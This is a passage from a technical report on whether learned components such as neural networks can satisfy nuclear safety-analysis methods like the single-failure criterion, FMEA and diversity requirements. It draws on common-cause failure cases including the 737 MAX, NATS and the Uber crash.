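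The plan complied with international rules. Before it reached Britain, a European system had added extra waypoints, as it normally does. The British software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit, accepting only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because the European system had added them. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it. The primary computer treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to protect the controllers. The secondary computer took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

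The second computer added no protection against this plan, because it had the same software and the same input and was certain to fail once the first had failed. The system had handled more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018, according to the NATS investigation quoted in The Stack's *Legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos*. If each computer failed on one plan in 15 million and the two failed independently, both would fail on the same plan about once in 225 trillion plans, or once in 75 million years at 3 million plans a year.

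The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but the Civil Aviation Authority found no reported safety occurrences resulting from it. Staff entered flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in normal busy periods, and air traffic managers held back departures to match. Manual entry worked because it did not depend on the faulty software. Holding back departures worked because aircraft on the ground could wait, whereas a rocket 30 seconds into its flight has no safe state.

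According to the IAEA, software works incorrectly when its specification is wrong or incomplete, when programmers misinterpret the specification, or when testing misses the sequence of signals that reveals a fault. The Ariane software had an incomplete specification and incomplete tests. The flight-planning software had run for five years before a combination of waypoints stopped it. Like these pairs of computers, two frozen copies of a neural network would fail together, because the same weights and the same readings give the same output.

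### One sensor with authority over a control surface

A design can also have redundant hardware and not use it. Boeing fitted two angle-of-attack sensors to the 737 MAX, one on each side of the nose, to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle became too large, a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any one flight.

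On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots countered it more than twenty times, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people.

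Engineers are familiar with angle-of-attack sensors and know that they can stick, break or read wrongly. The evidence was weak on how pilots would respond. In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on them to recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds, and so rated a false activation as too mild to require a second sensor. In effect, Boeing counted the crew as the backup. The previous crew on the same Lion Air aircraft did cut off the electric trim and land safely, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help, but nobody had shown that crews would do this reliably amid many warnings.

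Many of those warnings came from the same faulty sensor. It set off the captain's stall warning and corrupted his airspeed and altitude readings while MCAS was lowering the nose. The same fault therefore caused the emergency and made it harder for the pilots to respond. Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.

### Control and protection interaction

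Nuclear engineers use the term "control and protection interaction" for a related problem, in which one fault makes an ordinary control system create a dangerous condition and also disables the protection against it. A fault in the pressure transmitter that channel A shared with the control system is a simple example.

Clause 6.3 of IEEE Standard 603 deals with this. A correction sheet that IEEE issued in 1995 contains a decision chart for applying the clause. The analyst postulates a credible event and works through these questions:

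1. Does the event cause a non-safety system to act?
2. Does that action produce a condition that requires protective action?
3. Does the event, or anything that follows from it, also prevent protective action in the channels that provide the principal protection against that condition?

If any answer is no, the special requirements do not apply. If all three are yes, the designer must either provide alternative protection channels that the event cannot disable, such as ones that measure a different variable or use different equipment, or add separate equipment that detects the event and limits its consequences. This added equipment becomes part of the safety system. IEEE (2009), a later edition of the standard, still covers such interactions in clause 6.3 and has a separate clause on common-cause failure.

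Suppose the plant installs a learned filter that removes noise from the pressure signals and sends the result to the control system and all four trip comparators. A worn pump then produces a vibration unlike anything in the training data, and the filter's output settles well above the true pressure. The control system opens a spray valve to lower the pressure, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The real pressure falls past the trip point, so the answer to question 2 is yes. All four comparators still receive a high reading, so the answer to question 3 is yes. An isolation device would not help, because the signal is electrically normal. The designer needs another way to detect the falling pressure, such as unfiltered transmitters or a trip based on a different measurement.

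If the control system had its own transmitter and did not use the filter, the answer to question 1 would be no, and the chart would require nothing further. But the filter could still block all four channels in an accident with another cause, and an analyst who stopped at clause 6.3 would miss that failure.

An interaction of this kind can dominate the risk even if it is rare. Suppose pressure falls to the trip point once in ten years for reasons unrelated to the filter, and the protection system fails on 5 in 100,000 of these demands, as calculated earlier with a beta factor of 0.05. An unprotected pressure loss then happens about once in 200,000 years. If the filter also drives the pressure down once in 1,000 years, every one of those events is unprotected, because the same filter keeps the channels from tripping. The risk becomes about 200 times as large.

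### One disturbance in several power trains

Redundant channels are only as independent as their supplies. Forsmark 1, a boiling-water reactor in Sweden, has four trains of emergency power, each able to supply half of what the plant needs. Every train has a battery, a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply. One converter in the uninterruptible supply turns alternating current into direct current and charges the battery. Another, the inverter, turns direct current back into alternating current for equipment that must not lose power even briefly.

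On 25 July 2006, during maintenance in the plant's 400-kilovolt switchyard, someone opened a disconnector that was still live. According to the European Nuclear Society, the resulting arc short-circuited two phases. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but the disturbance also spread into the plant's own electrical system, and two of the four inverters failed.

OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) records that two of the diesel generators meant for this sort of event became inoperable. The devices that measured the diesels' speed took their power from the uninterruptible supplies, so the loss of an inverter also kept that train's diesel from taking over. Two of the four 500-volt divisions had no power for about 22 minutes, until operators switched them over by hand, according to the trade publication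 NS Energy. Meanwhile, the operators had trouble following events because they had lost many of their control-room readings, according to an event notice published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy.

The two remaining trains together had exactly enough capacity, so after only one short circuit the plant nominally had no margin for another failure. The event notice describes core cooling as more than adequate, and the Swedish regulator SKI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) reports no radioactive release. The notice nevertheless rates the event level 2 on the seven-level international scale, citing the common-cause failure of the inverters.

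The equipment's owners had evidence that it would work, but the evidence did not cover this disturbance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems and Grid Interaction* (2009) attributes some of the severity to features specific to Forsmark. It calls several other design issues generic because they came from common assumptions and design standards for protecting safety equipment against abnormal voltage. Operators of other plants could therefore have had the same gap in their evidence without knowing it.

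In each train, the diesel generator depended on the battery-backed supply that it was meant to back up. A diagram of the plant would show both, and an analyst could easily count them as two sources of power. The plant later changed the power source for the speed measurement in two of the trains.

Four learned filters, each with its own cabinet and power supply, would have a similar weakness if they all took their calibration values from the same file.

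### Removal of an independent layer

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, was fitted with Uber's developmental automated driving system and had one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the vehicle's own data.

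Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next few seconds it switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had specified. By then the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limit. It sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

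The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber both considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but leaving the factory system off removed a layer of protection that did not depend on Uber's software.

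Volvo later simulated how its system would have performed, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The vehicle avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result look better. The real vehicle was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, at the edge of the factory system's stated range for pedestrians, which goes up to 43 mph. Even so, the system would probably have greatly reduced the impact speed. The NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

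The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In a single-failure analysis, an analyst would have given Uber's system no credit because it was still under development. With the factory braking off, the operator was the only protection left, and her inattention was the single failure. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test vehicles. After the crash, the company restored the second operator and made Volvo's braking available during automated driving.

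Of the five cases, only the Uber vehicle is likely to have used a learned component, since developers usually train the classifiers that sort camera and lidar data into vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. But Uber's engineers chose the rules that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed the braking. The Ariane, flight-planning and MCAS software followed written rules, and the problem at Forsmark was electrical. We therefore can't use these cases to judge how often learned components fail, but they show what happens when engineers rely on a part, or a person, beyond the conditions for which they have evidence.

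Conventional engineering also let investigators trace the Ariane and NATS failures to specific causes. The Ariane investigators read the code and the recovered memory contents, reproduced the failure in simulation and identified the conversion that caused it. NATS could state the exact combination of waypoints that had stopped its computers and add a software filter to block it. After a neural network fails, engineers can replay the input and reproduce the wrong output, but they may not find a rule behind it that they can correct.

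### Four channels with one learned filter

In the four-channel example, each channel misses a demand with probability 0.001. Suppose a learned filter sits between the transmitters and all four comparators and hides the falling pressure on 1 in 100 demands. The effect is the same whether the channels share one filter or each has an identical copy, provided the copies are wrong on the same demands.

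Write f for the filter's probability of failure on demand and q for that of the four-channel system without it. The system fails if the filter fails. It can also fail for the old reasons when the filter works, so the total is

f + (1 − f)q.

With f = 0.01 and independent channels, q is 4 × 10⁻⁹ and the total is 0.01. With the beta factor of 0.05, q is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the total is 0.01005. Better transmitters or a fifth channel would reduce q, but the system would still fail on about 1 demand in 100. A single channel without a filter, which misses 1 demand in 1,000, would fail about a tenth as often as this four-channel system.

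An analyst can miss the problem by drawing the filter as four boxes, one in each channel. Failing one box at a time always leaves three channels working, so the design appears to pass even though a single defect affects all four boxes.

If f is unknown, so is the system's probability of failure on demand, which is at least f. Knowing q precisely does not help. Good everyday performance is a poor guide to f. Suppose low-pressure accidents account for one hour in ten years of operation. A filter that is wrong throughout that hour and right the rest of the time is right for more than 99.99% of its operating life, but its f is 1.

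The result depends heavily on how many channels use the filter. Apart from the filter, the channels in the table below are independent. In the last two columns, the filter is assumed to fail on every demand, under the analyst's rule for unqualified parts.

| Channels with the filter | System failure if f = 0.01 | System failure if f = 1 | Single-failure analysis if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
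| One | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
| Two | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ | Fails |
| Three or four | 0.01 | 1 | Fails |

If only channel A has the filter, the analyst assumes that A gives no signal and postulates a failure in B, and C and D still work. This uses up the plant's spare channel, so technicians can no longer bypass another one for maintenance. With the beta factor of 0.05, a completely useless filter in channel A raises the system's failures only from 5 to 5.3 in 100,000 demands. This calculation assumes that the filter cannot affect anything outside channel A. Each false call also leaves the plant one false signal away from an unnecessary shutdown.

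If channels A and B both contain the filter, both may be silent, and then C and D must both work. If f is 1, this arrangement fails on about 2 demands in 1,000, twice as often as a single ordinary channel. With the filter in three channels, a filter failure leaves only one channel that can call, so two calls are impossible and adding the filter to the fourth channel makes no further difference.

A learned component outside the trip path does not change the protection system's probability of failure on demand, but it can still make accidents more likely by increasing the number of demands. If a learned controller disturbs the plant often enough to raise demands from one in ten years to one a year, the expected number of unprotected events rises tenfold. Engineers who give the controller no credit therefore still have to limit how often it can cause a demand.

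A learned component could also provide an additional trip signal, able to call for a shutdown but not to cancel a call from the four ordinary channels. It could then catch accidents that the other channels miss, and the plant would be no worse off than before if it missed one. The drawback is false shutdowns, which interrupt production and put stress on equipment. Operators who have many of them will want to add a delay or a confirmation step, and either can take away the benefit. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual record from the same investigation, Uber added the one-second delay in its vehicle because false alarms might have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the delay took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

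## Can the failure modes of a learned component be listed?

A single-failure analysis needs a list of the ways each part can fail. Engineers usually make this list with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They take one part at a time, write down how it can fail, and work out how each failure affects the rest of the system. The resulting table is small for a relay. Engineers can fill in part of such a table for a neural network, but they have no way to complete it.

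### From a relay to a neural network

Suppose each protection channel ends in a relay. In normal operation, current through the relay's coil holds a contact closed. When the comparator trips, it cuts the current and a spring opens the contact, which the voting logic treats as a call for shutdown. The analysis might look like this:

| Failure mode | Possible causes | Effect on the channel | What reveals it |
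|---|---|---|---|
| Contact stays closed | Welded contact, broken spring | Stays silent | Periodic test |
| Contact opens by itself | Burnt-out coil, loose wire | Calls falsely | The false call |
| Contact opens late | Weak spring, dirt | Calls after it should have | Timing test |

A relay has a short list of failure modes because its contact has only two positions. The contact can be closed when it should be open, open when it should be closed, or slow to change. *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance* (Betancourt, Birla and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by the NRC and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, attributes only a few predetermined fault modes to devices of this kind. Engineers also know the physical causes of these failures, and because industry has used similar relays for decades, they can look up how often each one occurs.

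Now suppose that a neural network in a boiling-water reactor estimates the height of the water above the fuel. It takes twelve readings, including pressure, steam flow and several level instruments, and produces one number between 0 and 600 centimetres. A comparator trips the channel when the estimate falls below 300. The estimate can fail in these ways:

- too high, so that the channel stays silent when the water is low
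- too low, so that the channel calls falsely
- stuck at one value while the water level changes
- late, so that the channel calls after it should have
- oscillating around the true level, so that the call comes and goes

Any wrong number is either above or below the true level, so "too high" and "too low" cover every error. Engineers list the other modes separately because they develop over time and need different tests. The list is complete because the output is a single number within fixed limits. It would be as complete for a random number generator with the same range, so engineers can write it without knowing anything about the network.

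*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on using machine learning under the road-vehicle standard, argues that the standard's existing recommendations on failure analysis apply to learned components. These components have some faults of their own, such as a flawed training set, but every fault shows up as an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software take the same form. The argument is right about failure modes, but it doesn't help an engineer find which inputs will produce the incorrect output.

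### Modes, triggering conditions and probabilities

Many level instruments compare the weight of the water in the reactor vessel with the weight of a full column of water in a thin pipe. If the pressure in the vessel falls quickly, some of the water in the pipe can boil away, which makes the column lighter and the instrument read too high. If several of the network's readings come from such instruments and its training data contains no fast fall in pressure, the network may report plenty of water when there is little in an accident where the pressure falls quickly.

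The failure mode here is "too high". The triggering condition, the circumstance under which a latent defect produces a failure, is the fast fall in pressure. The probability of failure on demand depends on how many low-water accidents include that or any other triggering condition. People often confuse these three things when they say that nobody knows how neural networks fail.

| | Relay contact that stays closed | Network estimate that is too high |
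|---|---|---|
| Is the mode on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the conditions that produce it known? | Largely, from tests and inspection of failed relays | One is known in this example, and nobody can say how many others exist |
| Is its probability known? | Roughly, from service records | No, because comparable records do not exist |

An analyst who knows only the failure mode can still treat an unqualified part cautiously, by assuming its channel sends no signal. A less cautious analysis requires knowing which conditions trigger the failure. Without that knowledge, nobody can design a test for those conditions, rule them out in a particular accident, or judge whether two channels would fail on the same demand. A failure probability would also help, but it depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which engineers can only approximate for a complex environment.

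### Limited control and full autonomy

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a companion to the route map for ONR, classifies AI systems by how much they can do without an operator. Some only provide information or advice. Systems with limited control can take simple actions, such as moving one actuator or changing a plant setting within a fixed limit. Fully autonomous systems plan complex sequences of actions that affect several interdependent systems.

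When a learned component has only limited control, Adelard thinks engineers may gain some confidence that their list of its failure modes, such as values that are too high or too low, is complete. It is still hard to predict when the component will fail, because its output is often an erratic function of its inputs. This can also cause unexpected behaviour. For example, a little sensor noise may make the output oscillate when it should be constant. When the component has full autonomy, Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify all the possible sequences of actions, let alone work out which ones are safe.

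Suppose an autonomous system responds to a plant fault by choosing ten steps in a row from fifty possible actions. It can produce 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) different plans. Putting all the bad ones under a single failure mode, "wrong plan", would make the list complete but useless, because one wrong plan might waste a few minutes and another might drain the cooling water. A failure mode helps the analyst only if the failures it covers have similar effects, or if the design can withstand the worst of them. "Too high" meets this condition for the water-level network, because at worst it keeps a channel from signalling.

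Free text and images fail the test for the same reason as plans. A network that summarises the state of the plant might misstate a valve's position, leave out an alarm or make a large leak sound minor. Adelard notes that omissions and bias can be much harder to spot than incorrect information. A network that sharpens inspection photographs could erase a crack, add one or move it to another weld. The harm depends on the details of the error and on what the reader does next.

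For some outputs, the types of error can be listed, but the type alone doesn't determine whether an error is dangerous. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) analyses a network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Its errors fall into a few types, such as false negatives (missed pedestrians), false positives and incorrect classifications. Missing a pedestrian in one image may be harmless, but missing the same pedestrian in fifty consecutive images may be fatal. Burton's requirement therefore has to specify the range, the permitted error in position and the detection rate over a sequence of images.

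Designers can shorten the list of failure modes by giving the component fewer choices. If the autonomous system may choose only one of three approved procedures, an analyst can examine what happens when it chooses wrongly, but can't tell from this when it will do so.

### Why triggering conditions escape listing

A programmer who writes a level estimator has to decide what it should do when the level instruments disagree. The program might ignore some of them after a fast fall in pressure, and a reviewer could read that rule and look for cases it misses. In a neural network, training determines how much each instrument counts, and nobody writes the rule down. According to Adelard, the training data in effect serves as the specification, and showing that it matches the designers' intent is a significant challenge. If the designers could state the right answer for every input, they would probably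 program it directly.

A network can also learn a pattern that has nothing to do with the task. In Adelard's example, a network meant to find abnormalities in medical X-rays learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. It might then fail on an X-ray from another hospital. A doctor thinking about anatomy would be unlikely to list this triggering condition.

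*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes three errors that are built into learning. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model may not be able to represent the true relationship exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data is only a sample of the possible inputs. Optimisation error arises because training may stop before it finds the best settings for that data. All three measure how far the network is from the ideal, but they do not identify the inputs on which it is wrong.

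For familiar hardware, a single threshold can often describe a whole range of triggering conditions. If a relay's coil cannot hold the contact closed at 65% of its normal voltage, it cannot hold it at 60% either, so a technician only has to find the threshold. A neural network may have no such threshold. Small changes in its inputs can cause large changes in its output, so it might be accurate at a pressure of 50 bar and at 52 bar but badly wrong at 51 bar with a certain steam flow. The triggering conditions can be scattered among the possible inputs, and finding one gives little help in finding others. Someone who can manipulate the inputs may also search for these conditions and cause a failure with a very small change.

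The inputs also change after training, which engineers call distribution shift or data drift. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists two forms, covariate shift and concept drift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a plant begins to run at reduced power more often. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, if technicians move a level instrument to another height, the same twelve readings correspond to a different water level.

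Drift can be gradual, as when a sensor ages. Adelard notes that networks usually perform best on the kinds of input that were most common in training, so a description of a network's operating environment has to cover how often each kind of input occurs as well as the permitted range. Training on more varied data can make the network less sensitive to drift but somewhat less accurate under ordinary conditions. Håkansson and Blackett (2025) report in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* that most earlier AI applications in the industry were tailored to specific, detailed scenarios. Success in such a scenario is weak evidence of how an application will perform outside it. Designers can add a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs, but Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.

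For a single-failure analysis, the most troublesome unfamiliar inputs come from other failures. Adelard expects more unexpected behaviour from an AI component when something connected to it has failed, because training data rarely covers that situation. If a pressure transmitter sticks, the network receives a combination of readings that a healthy plant never produces. The analyst has to count everything a failure causes as part of the same failure, which here may include a network error that nobody can predict from the drawings.

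Even a list of known triggering conditions can go out of date when the network is retrained. Suppose engineers discover the problem with fast falls in pressure and retrain the network with several hundred simulated examples added to its training data. Its estimates in those accidents may improve, but its output for every other input can change too. Adelard expects such changes to introduce new errors and remove or alter old ones, in ways that may seem unrelated to the change. By contrast, NATS could block one combination of waypoints with a filter and leave the rest of its flight-planning software unchanged. After retraining, engineers have to repeat the tests and possibly the hazard analysis, the search for ways the system could cause harm.

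### Failures that nobody has identified or would notice

Under the single-failure criterion, the analyst must assume that every identifiable but nondetectable failure is already present. A welded contact that the monthly test misses is there all the time, but the network fails only while it is receiving an input that triggers the failure. Technicians could test the network with a thousand inputs every month and get a good answer each time, and it could still fail the next time pressure falls quickly.

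How the clause applies to the network depends on what it means to identify a failure. If naming the mode is enough, "too high on some untested input" is identifiable, and no periodic test can rule it out. The analyst must then assume it in every channel that uses the network, so a design with the network in all four channels fails the analysis before the analyst postulates any other failure. But if identifying a failure also means naming its trigger, the analysis omits any failure whose trigger nobody has found, and the design may pass. Naming the mode seems the better test, because an applicant could otherwise benefit from knowing less about the network.

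A failure may also go unnoticed while it is happening. If the true level is 250 centimetres and the network's estimate jumps to 450 in a tenth of a second, a simple check can reject the value. But if the estimate is a steady 340, it is within range, has no sudden jumps and lies above the trip point, so neither a simple check nor an operator has reason to question it.

In its route map, Adelard calls a failure of this kind undetectable. It may go unnoticed for some time, until it begins to affect other plant systems. For a component that significantly affects safety functions, Adelard rates the risk as medium if ordinary monitors or people would easily detect its failures, and high otherwise. The ratings exclude failure frequency because it may be hard to determine.

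### Attempts to repair hazard analysis

With Burton's causal model, an analyst traces a chain of events instead of searching for a broken part. A cause, such as missing training data, leaves an insufficiency in the network. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency and produces an error in the output. If later checks don't catch the error, the system fails. For the water-level network, the cause is that the training data contains no fast pressure falls, the insufficiency is that the network gives too much weight to certain level instruments, and the error is an estimate that is too high.

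Burton also defines acceptable behaviour without listing the right answer for every input. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output and G is the guarantee that the output must meet. For the water-level network, A might be that the pressure is between 10 and 75 bar and all the sensors are working. G might be that the estimate is never more than 10 centimetres above the true level. This gives engineers a clear definition of failure, but Burton accepts that they cannot prove the condition for every possible input in practice.

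In Burton's version of FMEA, each row of the table describes a kind of insufficiency. For missed pedestrians, one row lists poor generalisation as the insufficiency and an incomplete specification as one of its causes. The countermeasures are a balanced training set during design and a comparison with other sensor data during operation. For incorrect classification, the table lists no countermeasure during operation. Engineers can use such a table to find where they have no protection, but not to predict which pedestrian the network will miss.

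ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may operate. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios through varied testing and driving, but they can never show that they have found them all. According to Burton, the standard therefore requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, with validation targets to support the claim that the system meets it.

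An acceptance criterion that allows a small remaining probability of failure is more realistic for learned components than a list of failure modes that claims to be complete. However, it is hard to combine with the single-failure criterion, which makes no allowance for such a probability. The acceptance criterion is also useful only if developers can show they have met it.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the accident that must not happen. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on adapting the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes five steps. Applied to the water-level network, they might run as follows:

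1. Define the loss (damage to the fuel) and the hazard (too little water over the core).
2. Draw the control structure, including the sensors, the network, the voting logic, the pumps and the operators.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as starting the emergency pumps too late or stopping them too soon.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.
5. Derive requirements that prevent it.

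Engineers can complete the first three steps without knowing the network's weights. They may also find hazards in which every part works as designed. For example, an operator might stop a pump because the network correctly reports a high level, just before a valve opens and the level drops. In step 4, the analyst must again identify the triggering conditions. The analyst can write "the network's estimate is too high", but needs to know what would make it too high to write a useful requirement.

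*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes an extended version of STPA called DeepSTPA. It expands the control structure to cover the development process, so that the analyst also asks how data collection or training could introduce a hazard. It also models what individual layers of the network do, to find root causes, and demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency braking system. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system, reports difficulty dividing such a model into components or drawing it as a control structure. It also explains that such analyses are hard to validate because they try to predict failures that have not yet happened.

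Another method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), came from the process industries in the 1970s. A team reviews a design by combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with properties such as flow. "Reverse flow" prompts them to ask what would happen if liquid ran backwards through a pipe. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that the method looks for deviations from the design's intent. That works for the level estimate, which everyone agrees should match the true level, but less well inside the network, where no designer intended a particular weight to have a particular value.

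Adelard recommends research into guide words for AI faults, based on what it calls AI pathologies, such as data drift or a text generator inventing false content. For the water-level network, a team might try "unfamiliar", "plausible but wrong" and "retrained". "Unfamiliar pressure" could well prompt an experienced engineer to think of the boiling in the level instruments. But *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) reports that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field and that the results depend heavily on the analysts. A team without such an engineer might miss the boiling.

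Published catalogues of AI faults are useful for the same purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes itself as a living document that may be incomplete. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links failure modes to their causes, warning signs and controls. It adds planning and action failures in systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and communication failures in groups of such systems. These additions help analysts, but they also suggest that today's lists are missing entries.

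### Does ordinary software have the same problem?

An advocate of learned components can object that ordinary complex software has no complete list of triggering conditions either, yet nuclear plants use it in protection systems. The evidence supports this. Betancourt and colleagues liken finding latent software faults with FMEA to looking for a needle in a haystack. They reviewed four cases, including the Ariane 5 failure and one at the Bruce-4 reactor in Canada, and concluded that FMEA could not have helped find the underlying fault in any of them.

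The NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* reaches a similar result. NRC staff found six methods of applying FMEA to software, but no sound technical basis for requiring plants to use any of them. Regulators mostly address software faults by regulating how developers work and by setting separate rules for defects shared between channels. If they treated "wrong on some untested input" as an identifiable but nondetectable failure in every program, four channels running the same software would fail the single-failure analysis too.

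The comparison is weaker for the number of errors engineers expect. Betancourt and colleagues note that software contains only an extremely small fraction of the faults it could have. Programmers try to remove every fault they find. A network that gives a good estimate for 99.9% of a million test inputs is wrong on 1,000 of them, and its developers may consider that a success. They know it will also be wrong on some future inputs, while programmers can at least hope that no faults remain.

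Engineers can also read ordinary code. Betancourt and colleagues describe how the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute applied an adapted form of fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, to one small, critical software module. The analysis revealed a defect that formal verification and testing had both missed. Engineers usually cannot examine a network's weights this way. When programmers find a fault in readable code, they can usually correct it without changing the program's behaviour everywhere else.

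These differences are matters of degree. Engineers can read a small decision tree, a learned model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, more easily than an old program with a million lines of code and missing documentation. They could check every branch of the tree against what they know about the plant. They have no equivalent check for a large neural network. Some conventional software is almost as hard to understand, which is a reason to be stricter with that software.

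## Do redundant or diverse models fail independently?

Engineers who cannot list the inputs that make a component fail can still add a second component that works on those inputs. This approach is called diversity, and it means performing the same function in different ways so that one defect does not disable them all. Four copies of the same program are redundant but not diverse. Two programs written by separate teams provide some diversity, as does a pressure trip backed up by a temperature trip. How much this helps depends on how often both fail on the same demand.

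### Why regulators ask for diversity

Concern about common-mode failure is older than digital protection systems. In early 1969, US regulators asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for it, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). General Design Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity in function, component design or principle of operation "to the extent practical".

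In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a four-point policy for digital systems in response to staff paper SECY-93-087. The policy appears in the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*. An applicant had to assess the whole protection system for common-mode failures and analyse each one together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a diverse means of performing either the same function or a different one that would serve. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the safety computer.

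The commissioners placed these failures outside the design basis, the set of events that a plant must withstand under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Single failures fall within it because engineers expect some to occur during a plant's life. The NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary* lists a conservative analysis for a single malfunction and a best-estimate analysis for a digital design defect. A conservative analyst might assume that an accident starts at slightly more than full power with the least favourable temperatures, while a best-estimate analyst can assume normal starting conditions and count on any equipment that the defect does not affect.

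A regulator can therefore license four channels that run the same program and pass the single-failure analysis, even if a shared defect would disable all four, as long as something else would shut the reactor down.

This milder treatment suits a learned component poorly. The NRC's glossary describes events beyond the design basis as ones that engineers judged too unlikely to consider fully in the design, but a network's developers know that it will be wrong on some inputs.

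The nuclear industry wanted more freedom to use defences other than diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the US industry's trade association, combines system-theoretic process analysis with the plant's risk model. Engineers assume that the digital system fails completely and calculate how much this raises the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The larger the increase, the stronger the defences must be, and diversity is one of several that are permitted.

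This first calculation does not require a failure probability for the software, which helps when none is available. The later steps rely more on judgement, because engineers score how well each defence would work and compare the scores with a benchmark.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) asked the NRC commissioners, on the staff's behalf, to accept risk-informed arguments, including arguments for having no diverse automatic system. The commissioners agreed, with edits, on 25 May 2023 (SRM-SECY-22-0076). Veil (2023) gives the revised text in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, a memo to NRC staff. An applicant can now show that a shared defect is reasonably prevented, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little risk. A diverse means is still required when the failure is risk-significant and the applicant cannot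 show that other measures are adequate.

### A defence-in-depth and diversity assessment, step by step

The NRC's 2024 guidance, Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, explains how its staff review these assessments. Suppose a plant replaces the four analogue comparators in its low-pressure trip with four computers that run the same program. The assessment might go as follows:

1. Rank the system. A reactor trip system has high safety significance, so it needs a detailed assessment. A chiller that cools the control room gets less scrutiny because operators have other ways to deal with the heat.
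2. Find what the channels share. This includes requirements, code, networks and power supplies, as well as interactions that nobody intended.
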